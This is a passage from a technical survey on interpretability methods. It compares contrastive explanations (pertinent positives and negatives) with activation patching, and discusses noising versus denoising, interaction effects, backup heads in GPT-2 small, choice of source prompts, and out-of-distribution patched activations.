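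The term with $\kappa$ is a hinge loss, a penalty that stops falling once the search has met its goal by a margin of $\kappa$. Suppose the network scores the image 6 for "3" and 2 for "5", its second choice, and that $\kappa = 1$. The loss for the pertinent negative starts at 4, falls as the gap closes, and reaches its minimum of −1 when "5" leads by 1. After that, only the other terms can be reduced, which keeps the change small. For the pertinent positive the signs are reversed, and "3" has to stay ahead by 1.

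The two middle terms form the elastic net, which combines a sum of absolute values with a sum of squares. The absolute values push small entries to exactly zero, and the squares discourage very large ones. In each round, the optimiser takes a gradient step, moves every entry towards zero by $\beta$, and clips the result to the permitted range. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Dhurandhar and colleagues used, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and an entry of 0.08 becomes 0.

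The last term penalises images that the autoencoder cannot reproduce. Adding it made both parts of the explanation larger and easier to read. In an image of a 2, a small piece of the tail was enough to keep the prediction without this term, whereas the version with the term kept a thicker tail and more of the curve. The network was equally confident in both, so the small piece of tail was the smallest sufficient set, and the autoencoder term replaced it with something a person would recognise.

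The pertinent positives always kept the original class and the pertinent negatives always changed it, which is what the searches optimise for. Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked experts to judge explanations of 45 invoices that a network had rated for fraud risk. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% and 88.2% of the explanations from two methods that highlight relevant features, so the advantage of pertinent positives was only one or two invoices. Those two methods produce nothing comparable to a pertinent negative. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties.

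### A pertinent negative is a counterfactual

The 3 with the added stroke is an ordinary counterfactual. Artelt and Hammer (2020) formalize this in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, where they define a pertinent negative as the $\delta$ with the smallest $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ for which the classifier assigns $x + \delta$ to a chosen target class. Substituting $x' = x + \delta$ turns this into a counterfactual search for the $x'$ in the target class that minimizes $\lVert x - x'\rVert_1$. Any algorithm for counterfactuals can therefore find pertinent negatives.

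The argument leaves out the rule that a pertinent negative can only add. Under this rule, every pertinent negative is still a counterfactual, but the nearest counterfactual may not be a pertinent negative. The refused loan applicant, who has an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000, could get the loan with £10,000 less debt, but reducing the debt counts as a deletion. A search that can only add has to raise the income by £20,000 instead.

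Finding a pertinent positive is a different problem, which Artelt and Hammer solve in two phases. The first shrinks the features as far as possible without changing the class. The second moves the features that are still above zero back towards their original values. For the approved applicant with an income of £60,000 and a debt of £15,000, the first phase returns an income of £30,000 and no debt. The model ignores debt up to £10,000, so this scores exactly 3, just enough for approval. The second phase restores the income to £60,000 and leaves the debt at zero, so her income is sufficient for approval. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, note that one can require the kept features to match their original values exactly or only to stay close to them.

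The refused applicant has no useful pertinent positive, because the lender would also refuse someone with no income and no debt, so the first phase deletes everything. Artelt and Hammer recommend giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or forcing some features to stay. They also allow a default value other than zero. If the default is a typical applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £10,000, whom the lender approves, then restoring the refused applicant's debt lowers the score from 4 to 2 and brings back the refusal. Restoring his income only lowers it to 3, which is still an approval. His debt is now the pertinent positive because the new default changes what it means to turn a feature off, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

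### Adding something to a colour photograph

Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that a colour image's most common pixel value could serve as its blank background. Several of them also worked with Luss, Chen and colleagues on *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2019), which describes a problem with this kind of definition. Raising an object's pixel values can make it vanish into a bright background, even though the method counts this as an addition.

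They define addition through attributes such as "bangs" or "heavy makeup". A function $g_i$ measures how strongly attribute $i$ is present, and the search moves through a generative latent space, as in REVISE. For a decoded image $x' = G(z')$, two new terms replace the add-only rule and the elastic net:

$$\gamma \sum_i \max\{g_i(x) - g_i(x'),\, 0\} + \beta\,\lVert g(x')\rVert_1$$

The first penalises any attribute that gets weaker, and the second keeps the number of strong attributes small. The remaining terms in the objective are a hinge loss and two distances, one between images and one between latent vectors.

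Luss and colleagues explained a classifier that sorts celebrity photographs by age, sex and whether the person is smiling. In one case, adding brown hair, makeup and bangs changed the prediction from a young smiling man to an old smiling woman. When they changed the penalty to favour fewer attributes, the search added only one, and the new prediction was a young man who was not smiling. A user would learn about a different boundary of the classifier from each result.

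The add-only rule is now a penalty, so the search can break it. For example, one explanation of a face that the classifier labels female removed the bangs. The photographs of skin lesions had no labelled attributes, so Luss and colleagues used dimensions of the latent space instead. The resulting explanations list both "lighter" and "darker" as additions, and both "rounder" and "more oval". It is hard to say what absence means for such features, so these explanations are best read as ordinary counterfactuals.

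For pertinent positives, Luss and colleagues split each photograph into 200 patches of similar pixels and kept as few as possible. On faces, 16 patches were enough on average. LIME, a method for highlighting relevant regions, selected 75 patches, but the classifier gave its original answer only 30% of the time when given just those patches, so regions that matter to a prediction need not be sufficient for it. For moles, the pertinent positives were single patches, which Luss and colleagues attribute to heavy bias in the dataset. Presumably the classifier called almost any image a mole, the same problem as in the refused applicant example.

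### Sets of features and patched components

A pertinent positive resembles a circuit because both are small sets of parts that preserve the answer when the rest is removed. The benchmark *MIB* tests circuits in this way. A pertinent negative resembles a noising patch that flips the answer. The minimum-edit search over image cells looks for the smallest such patch, so it comes closest to a pertinent negative. But there are several differences.

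Most patching experiments score components one at a time, while pertinent positives and negatives are sets. Heimersheim and Nanda note that even researchers who test a whole circuit usually don't claim it is the smallest one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested sets of neurons in small language models, using questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons together with those from the run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" (Simba). Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

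Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that flipped the answer contained between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it. These are small studies, and the results apply only to the 12 neurons selected in each case, but finding that 12 neurons change the answer clearly doesn't mean that all 12 are needed.

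A patch replaces old activations with new ones, so its effect can come from either the removal or the insertion. In Yavuz's experiments, copying the neurons raised the score for the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered the score for the correct answer by 3.7. Patching in activations from an unrelated question of the same kind also reduced the correct answer's lead by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect came from losing the old values. A pertinent negative avoids this ambiguity because it leaves all the original features in place.

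Another difference is that a late component's activation is computed from earlier ones, whereas pixels are not computed from one another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to bring back "Prize", because that value already reflects the head's output. A search for the smallest set to restore would therefore return the neuron and leave out the head. Circuit tests avoid this by patching the components outside the circuit and letting those inside recompute their values.

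Finally, a patching experiment uses another input as the background. A pertinent positive keeps its features against a blank image, while denoising restores activations in a run where every other component still processes the second prompt. With the typical applicant as the default, the search for a pertinent positive in the loan model also used another input as the background, moving one person's features into another person's application.

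### What "absent" means inside a network

In MNIST, a pixel value of zero means "no ink" because the digits are white on black. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero generally has no such meaning. Mueller makes an exception for units that are normally at zero, such as SAE features. For other units, "absent" can mean at least three things. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes projects that overwrite activations with zeros (zero ablation), with their average over a dataset (mean ablation), or with their values on another input, and prefers the last.

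Choosing between zeroing neurons and patching in their values from other inputs can reverse a finding. In another experiment, Yavuz gave a small model ten questions about capitals with two possible answers each, and selected 12 neurons by how much zeroing them hurt performance. Zeroing all 12 reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 from a typical size of 2.53. The model depended on these neurons being on, but there was no sign that they carried information about Paris or Stockholm. Zero ablation detects such a constant signal because it removes it, while patching is designed to leave it in place.

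Some neurons respond to what is missing, and for them zero is an even worse stand-in for "no signal". Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and some other source of positive input. A simple case is

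$$n = \max(0,\, 1 - m)$$

where $m$ detects the fur of a Leonberger and $n$ supports the class "Border Collie". On a picture of a Border Collie, $m = 0$ and $n = 1$. Setting $n$ to zero puts it in the state it would have if someone had added Leonberger fur to the picture. A deletion inside the network thus matches an addition to the image, and a rule such as "only delete" doesn't carry over from pixels to activations.

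Hesse and colleagues first trained a tiny network to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. Its "no green" output had a positive connection to a channel for red and blue and a negative one to a channel for green, as in the construction above. When they applied the cell-copying method of Goyal and colleagues to this network, the method picked out the green pixel but couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence or absence, since a swap removes one thing and adds another.

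They then looked for the effect in networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch came from images that activated the unit least, from images that activated it most, or from a random place. The average activations were:

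| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches cover as much of the image and have equally abrupt edges, so covering part of the image can't explain the large drops in the two convolutional networks. The difference is smaller in the vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The experiment shows that many units respond negatively to something, but it gives less evidence of how much the final predictions depend on this. Hesse and colleagues address that with a few examples in which features of a similar breed or species suppress a unit that responds to another.

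Their last experiment does change the networks' predictions. They trained networks on skin-lesion images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. An ordinary network got none of the malignant lesions right when the researchers put patches beside them. Training with a penalty on using the patch as evidence for "benign" raised this to only 17%, because the network could still use a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". A penalty on both uses raised it to 43%. On images without patches, this last network was as accurate as one trained on unbiased data, 81% on average. But it got 88% of malignant lesions right without patches, compared with 43% with them, so it still relied partly on the patch.

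A pertinent negative would be a natural way to find this shortcut, since adding a patch to a malignant lesion changes the first network's output. Hesse and colleagues object that existing methods treat black pixels as absent features, although black can carry meaning in a photograph, and that counterfactuals that swap content delete some of the original. A search that only adds realistic features would avoid both problems, and Hesse and colleagues suggest generated counterfactuals as future work.

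### AND and OR

Whether a patch finds a component depends on how the network combines it with others. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, $A$ and $B$, that feed a third. Both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. The third component therefore outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, whether it computes $A$ AND $B$ or $A$ OR $B$.

Noising $A$ means setting it to 0 while $B$ stays at 1. The AND output falls to 0, so the experiment finds $A$, but the OR output stays at 1 and the experiment misses it. Denoising $A$ means setting it to 1 while $B$ stays at 0. Now the AND output stays at 0 and the OR output rises to 1. The table adds the smallest sets that a search could return:

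| | $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ OR $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise $A$ alone | 1 → 0, found | 1 → 1, missed |
| Denoise $A$ alone | 0 → 0, missed | 0 → 1, found |
| Smallest sets to keep | $\{A, B\}$ | $\{A\}$ or $\{B\}$ |
| Smallest sets to change | $\{A\}$ or $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ |

If 0 means absent, the third row gives the pertinent positives of the input (1, 1). They are also the pertinent negatives of the input (0, 0), because keeping a feature on a blank background produces the same input as adding it to a blank one. So pertinent positives do not always correspond to denoising, nor pertinent negatives to noising. Noising deletes features here, but it adds them when the second input has more of them.

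The last row corresponds to what the literature on logic-based explanations calls a contrastive explanation. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines it as a set of features for which some new values change the prediction while all other features keep their original values, provided that no smaller subset would also work. This definition allows both additions and deletions. For the OR gate, the contrastive explanation contains both components, although neither is necessary by itself.

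Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the first two rows to sort a network's connections, searching for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Connections found only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, and those found only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates. Connections found in both belong to what they call ADDER gates, which sum their inputs, as the loan model does. They also prove a version of the third and fourth rows. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output contains every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the output contains only one input to each AND gate but every input to each OR gate.

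They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Removing one input to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, and removing one input to an OR gate did little. This is partly true by definition, since a connection only counts as part of an OR gate if the noising search left it out. More informatively, the OR gates almost always joined components that earlier researchers had assigned the same function, while the AND gates joined components with different functions.

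The sorting requires the two circuits to be equally strict. If the noising circuit includes many more connections than the denoising one, some ADDER connections will look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues give the two circuits the same number of connections, which is a reasonable convention but an assumption. The labels also depend on which input the researcher calls clean. If (0, 0) is the clean input, setting $A$ to 1 while $B$ stays at 0 counts as noising rather than denoising, so an AND gate behaves like an OR gate.

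### Causes that a single change misses

The OR gate is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for an effect. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that in such cases patching shares a weakness with the counterfactual theory of causation it is based on, which the philosopher David Lewis developed in the 1970s. In the theory's simplest version, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same time. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and without Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it. Noising components one at a time applies the same test, so it can miss all of the redundant causes.

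Mueller argues that even though activations are continuous, a redundant component can have a very small effect when a later unit saturates. Suppose a downstream neuron has the activation $\sigma(6A + 6B - 3)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which levels off at 0 and 1. The activation is almost 1 with both inputs on, 0.95 with one on, and 0.05 with neither. Noising $A$ alone gives 5% of the full effect, while denoising $A$ alone gives 95%. Researchers usually keep only components whose effect is above some threshold, and under noising a threshold of 10% would discard both $A$ and $B$.

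Mueller argues that missing even a few components in a very large network may matter, because the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of features more redundantly than others, noising will consistently miss those kinds.

Causal experiments on networks are still useful despite these problems. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that every science that intervenes on complex systems has to deal with overdetermination, and that researchers have practical ways to do so. Mueller agrees that the counterfactual theory is sufficient if researchers interpret it correctly, and recommends both removing activations where they are high and inserting them where they are low.

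*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Joseph Halpern's refinement of the simple test, which holds some facts fixed during the comparison. In its example, Alice has bad credit, but a lender refuses her a loan because she is a woman and so never checks it. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and refused anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that no check failed, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender counts as a cause. This method doesn't help with the OR gate, because holding $B$ at its actual value of 1 keeps the output at 1. Denoising avoids this problem by holding $B$ at its counterfactual value.

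Another response is to remove a feature everywhere at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a single unit that separates function words from content words hardly changed a language model's predictions. It attributes this to training having spread the feature redundantly over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them. This requires knowing the direction and carries the same risk of removing too much as INLP.

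It is less clear how often noising misses important components in practice. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one carrier of some information is sufficient, but ablation shows that no single carrier is necessary. This proves that such cases are possible, and the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 suggest that they also occur in trained models. But in the same task, some heads only take over when others fail, so some of these gates may contain a backup instead of two simultaneous causes. In Yavuz's experiments, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90), which fits Mueller's expectation that most redundant causes have some visible effect. However, Yavuz chose neurons largely by their individual effects, which would exclude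 those that matter only together.

Noising and denoising together can also miss redundant causes. Consider ($A$ OR $B$) AND $C$, with all three at 1 in the clean run and at 0 in the counterfactual run. Noising $A$ has no effect because $B$ is still on, and denoising $A$ has no effect because $C$ is still off. Both experiments therefore miss $A$ and, by symmetry, $B$. The analysis by Chen and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output.

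A search for a sufficient set does find them. The search starts from the clean run and noises the components one after another, leaving each one noised if the answer stays the same and restoring it if not. Noising $A$ leaves the answer at 1. Noising $B$ as well changes the answer, and so does noising $C$, so the search restores both and returns $\{B, C\}$. If it starts with $B$, it returns $\{A, C\}$. These are the circuit's two pertinent positives, and finding each one takes three runs. Greedy circuit-discovery methods work much like this, and Chen and colleagues note that which input these methods keep from an OR gate can depend on the order of the search. Repeating the search in different orders and comparing the results would show which components are interchangeable.

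## How the distance to the counterfactual affects a patching result

Counterfactual searches minimise the distance to the original input, whereas in patching studies the researcher usually sets that distance by hand when writing the source input. For example, each source prompt in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) removes the cue the task depends on through a minimal change that keeps the number of tokens the same.

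There is often more than one reasonable way to choose the source prompt. The earlier prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", has the answer "Mary" and is an example of a task called indirect-object identification. One possible source replaces only the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the answer to "John". Another replaces all three names with unrelated ones, such as Alice, Bob and Carol. Patching from these two sources leads to different conclusions about which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for the task.

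### Four runs and the interaction effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace such differences to an interaction effect, a quantity from the statistics of how causes act through intermediate steps. Let $Y(m, p)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ and one component takes its value from prompt $m$, where 1 stands for the clean prompt and 0 for the counterfactual one. The experiment needs four runs. $Y(1,1)$ and $Y(0,0)$ are the ordinary clean and counterfactual runs, $Y(0,1)$ is the noising run and $Y(1,0)$ is the denoising run. The two patching effects are

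$$\text{noising} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

and the interaction effect is the first minus the second:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Both patches change the same component between the same two values, so the interaction measures how much the effect of that change depends on which prompt the rest of the network is processing.

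The interaction of $A$ is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$ for the earlier gate $A$ AND $B$, and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for $A$ OR $B$. In the loan model, with the approved applicant as the clean input and the refused one as the counterfactual, the four scores for the income activation are 5, 2, 4 and 1, so its interaction is $5 - 2 - 4 + 1 = 0$.

A researcher who already has noising results needs only one more patched run per component to measure the interaction, because all components share the same two unpatched runs.

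### Why a closer source input lowers the interaction

Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the component and reaches the later layers by another route. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert\, \lVert \delta_B \rVert\, \max \lVert H \rVert$$

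where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation that the component adds to. It measures the curvature of the later computation. $\bar H$ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs, and the maximum is over the same region.

Suppose the component moves gradually from its counterfactual value to its clean one. The output changes at some rate along the way, and if the later computation is nonlinear, this rate can depend on the state of the bypass. The interaction is the difference in this rate between the bypass's counterfactual and clean states, added up over the whole move. It is zero if the component doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if the later computation adds their contributions.

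To see what happens as the source moves closer, suppose the output is the product of a component and its bypass, a smooth version of an AND gate. The component and the bypass both equal 1 in the clean run and $1 - d$ in the counterfactual run.

| Distance $d$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

At $d = 1$ the two experiments give opposite results on whether the component matters. At $d = 0.1$ their results are almost the same, because the interaction shrinks with the square of the distance, while the noising effect shrinks only in proportion to the distance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in real models the interaction grew roughly linearly with distance. The formula gives this result if only the change in the component grows and the other two factors stay about the same.

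The bound only limits how large the interaction can be. Small changes guarantee a small interaction unless the curvature is very high, but large changes can produce no interaction, as in the loan model.

### How far the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by noising and by denoising, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order. The score was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing between "is" and "are". On indirect-object identification, it was 0.919 with the swapped name and 0.509 with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

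The drop from 0.919 to 0.509 fits the bound, but distance may not fully explain it. The swapped sentence still mentions one name twice, while the sentence with unrelated names repeats none, so the second source is further away and also removes a different cue. The low figure for GPT-2 medium suggests that the result also depends on the model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested transformers produced by Tracr, a compiler that turns human-written programs into network weights, and found that the interaction was close to zero in 99 of 129 programs. A likely reason is that compiling a program doesn't require backups or spreading one job over several heads, both of which training often produces. Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right answer is known, but a method that works on them may fail on a trained model where interactions are large.

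### Name movers and their backups

Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect-object identification. Early heads, including the induction heads, detect that a name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name to the output. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, contributed to the answer after the researchers disabled the name movers.

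The table gives the effects of six of these heads over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names. The first part of each label is the layer, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
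| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect. Its clean output already contains "Mary", so restoring that output alone changes the answer a lot. Noising the head has little effect because the rest of the network compensates for most of the loss. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head by one measure and the third most harmful by the other.

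The induction head shows the opposite pattern. Noising it in the clean run removes the signal that "John" is a repeat. Restoring the head in the other run has almost no effect, presumably because that prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy. A researcher who used only denoising would therefore discard this head, while one who used only noising would underrate the name movers.

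Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about backups. They cite an earlier finding that backups replace about 70% of what a disabled component contributed, which leaves 30% for a noising experiment to detect. But here head 9.9 keeps only about 11% of its denoising effect, and head 9.6 seems to do harm. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also reports that 9.9 and two other heads show almost no effect when patched one at a time but contribute clearly in pairs.

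A negative interaction does not reliably identify a backup head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by patching heads together and subtracting the sum of their separate effects from the joint effect. Four of the eight backups behave much like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled. The single-head interaction shows that a head's effect depends on context, but it does not identify which other heads are responsible.

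Large groups of heads also interact. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model choose the right name while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

Researchers can account for backup heads without changing the source input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head while the model is intact. Its method therefore first removes the main heads, then looks for heads whose effects grow.

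In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) instead hold some components downstream of the patch at their clean values, so they can't compensate, and average over many choices of which to hold. Under ordinary noising, the backups as a group scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With downstream components held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. These scores fit the heads' known roles better. But when the researchers used the technique to search for circuits, fixing every eligible component made the circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Scoring sets of heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, helped on all three models they tested.

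### Which part of the prompt changes

A patching result depends on what the source input changes as well as on its distance. Zhang and Nanda used denoising on the same task and found only one of the three name movers when they replaced the second mention of the repeated name. When they instead changed the two names in the first half of the sentence, almost every variant of the experiment found all three. The second change highlights the heads that carry names because it replaces the names themselves, whereas the first keeps the same two names and changes which of them is the answer.

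Adding random noise to a word is a more drastic change than replacing it with another word. On clean prompts, the name movers direct 58% of their attention to the correct name. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, this fell to 26%, with another 21% on the wrong name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference when the source was a real sentence, but only about half of it when the source was noise. The noise evidently disturbed more than the information the researchers wanted to remove. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible and using noise only when there is no suitable replacement.

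The source input affects the result so much that the benchmark *MIB* treats it as part of the task definition and uses a fixed set of source inputs. For instance, if the source replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different problem from preferring it to the other name in the sentence. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used the same inputs to compare eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams.

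A fixed source makes a comparison fair but can still be uninformative. *Query Circuits* (2025) points out that some of the benchmark's multiple-choice sources only relabel the options, from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Components that choose a label will respond to this change. Components that recall the science needed for the answer may behave the same way in both runs, in which case patching them will have no effect.

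### Choosing the nearest source input that changes the answer

Patching could borrow the rule that counterfactual explanations use. For an original input $x$, the source would be

$$x' = \arg\min_{u}\; d(x, u) \quad \text{such that the model answers } u \text{ differently from } x$$

where $u$ ranges over realistic inputs. This would replace an informal choice with an explicit one. By the bound, it should also lower the interaction, so that noising and denoising agree more often. Similar classes also tend to need smaller patches, as with the bird photographs.

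*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for near sources. It studies a language model trained on proteins. Each input contains a segment of amino acids that occurs twice, with one amino acid hidden in one copy, and the model predicts the hidden amino acid from the other copy. The source inputs disrupt that copy. One kind replaces every amino acid in it with the most similar substitute, according to a standard table based on evolution. The other kinds replace half of the amino acids with very dissimilar ones, shuffle the segment, or mask it.

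On approximate repeats, where the two copies differ slightly, the most similar substitutes gave the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance. On exact repeats, the dissimilar substitutes did about as well. Using a near source apparently lost little of importance in this case. The larger circuits found with other sources contained most of the same components, and the small circuits still worked when Pomerants and colleagues tested them against those sources. The researchers conclude that the choice of source affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it reveals.

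The name task gives the opposite result. With the swapped name, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, although head 5.5 ranks second with unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the more distant source, even though its results contain much more interaction. Zhang and Nanda detected one of the two induction heads they looked for with a swapped name, so the swap may not hide these heads as completely as the ranking suggests, although they used denoising and a different cut-off.

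The two tasks probably differ because the near source removes the relevant cue in only one of them. Substituting similar amino acids still destroys the exact match between the two copies, which is the cue the model relies on. Swapping the name leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so heads that detect repetition can still detect it. A near source seems to work well when the small change removes the cue whose processing the researcher wants to find, but a change can alter the model's answer without removing that cue.

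In the loan model, the nearest approved input to the refused applicant has the same income and £10,000 less debt. Its representation is $(3, 0)$, compared with $(3, 1)$ for the original. Copying the income activation changes nothing, because it is 3 in both runs, so patching attributes the whole effect to debt. With the earlier source, an applicant with an income of £60,000, income accounted for three quarters of the gap. The nearest source removes every difference that isn't needed to change the answer. This keeps a counterfactual explanation short, but it also removes evidence a researcher needs to find all the components the model uses.

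Minimising the distance also requires choosing how to measure it. The bound depends on changes in activations, which can be very different from changes in the input. In the loan model, the first £10,000 of debt doesn't change the representation at all. In the protein experiments, either of two sources could count as nearer, depending on whether distance means biochemical similarity or the number of edits. Replacing every amino acid with a similar one keeps the sequence biochemically close to the original. Replacing half of them with dissimilar ones makes fewer edits, but it disrupted the model's predictions almost as much as replacing all of them with dissimilar ones.

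Measuring distance in activations would match the bound better, but it requires choosing a layer. It could also favour sources that barely affect the component under study. If $\delta_M$ is zero, both the interaction and the patching effect disappear.

It is safer to use the nearest source as one of several. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model, because they make it easier to tell what a component responds to, and wide changes for confirming a complete circuit. The induction heads are a reason to include a wider change during exploration too, because a head missed at that stage may never enter the hypothesis. Running all four passes at each distance would also show where noising and denoising begin to give different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for treating the interaction as this kind of information instead of trying to eliminate it.

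Even then, a single pair of inputs is weak evidence about a component's usual role. For 22 of the 26 heads in the name circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean. A counterfactual explanation needs to hold for only one input, so the nearest source can suit a patching study of one answer. A study of how the model performs a task in general needs many originals, and sources that together vary every cue the task involves.

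## How edited activations leave the model's natural distribution

A patched run combines activations from two inputs. The network may never produce that combination on any ordinary input, even if it often produces each activation separately. If so, the patched state lies outside the natural distribution of activations, and the later layers were not trained to process it, so their outputs may not be meaningful.

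This problem doesn't arise in the loan model if any income can occur with any debt. Copying the approved applicant's income activation into the refused applicant's run gives $(6, 1)$, which is also how the model represents someone with an income of £60,000 and a debt of £20,000. If everyone with a high income had little debt, no applicant would produce $(6, 1)$.

### Swapping one coordinate

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that for most shapes of the natural distribution, some patches must leave it. In their simplest case, the natural states of a class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Two of these states, on the edge of the disc, are $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

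$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$$

This is the worst case. For two points drawn at random from the disc, the patched point falls outside it only about 9% of the time.

In general, patching can never leave a set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. This is because patching can build any combination by copying values from natural states into one state, one coordinate at a time. If no patch leaves the set, every combination must already be in it. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Patching can therefore leave a disc, a ball or a tilted ellipse, but not the box formed by the loan model's states.

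Grant and colleagues also used the earth mover's distance to measure how far three kinds of edit move activations in language models. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to form another.

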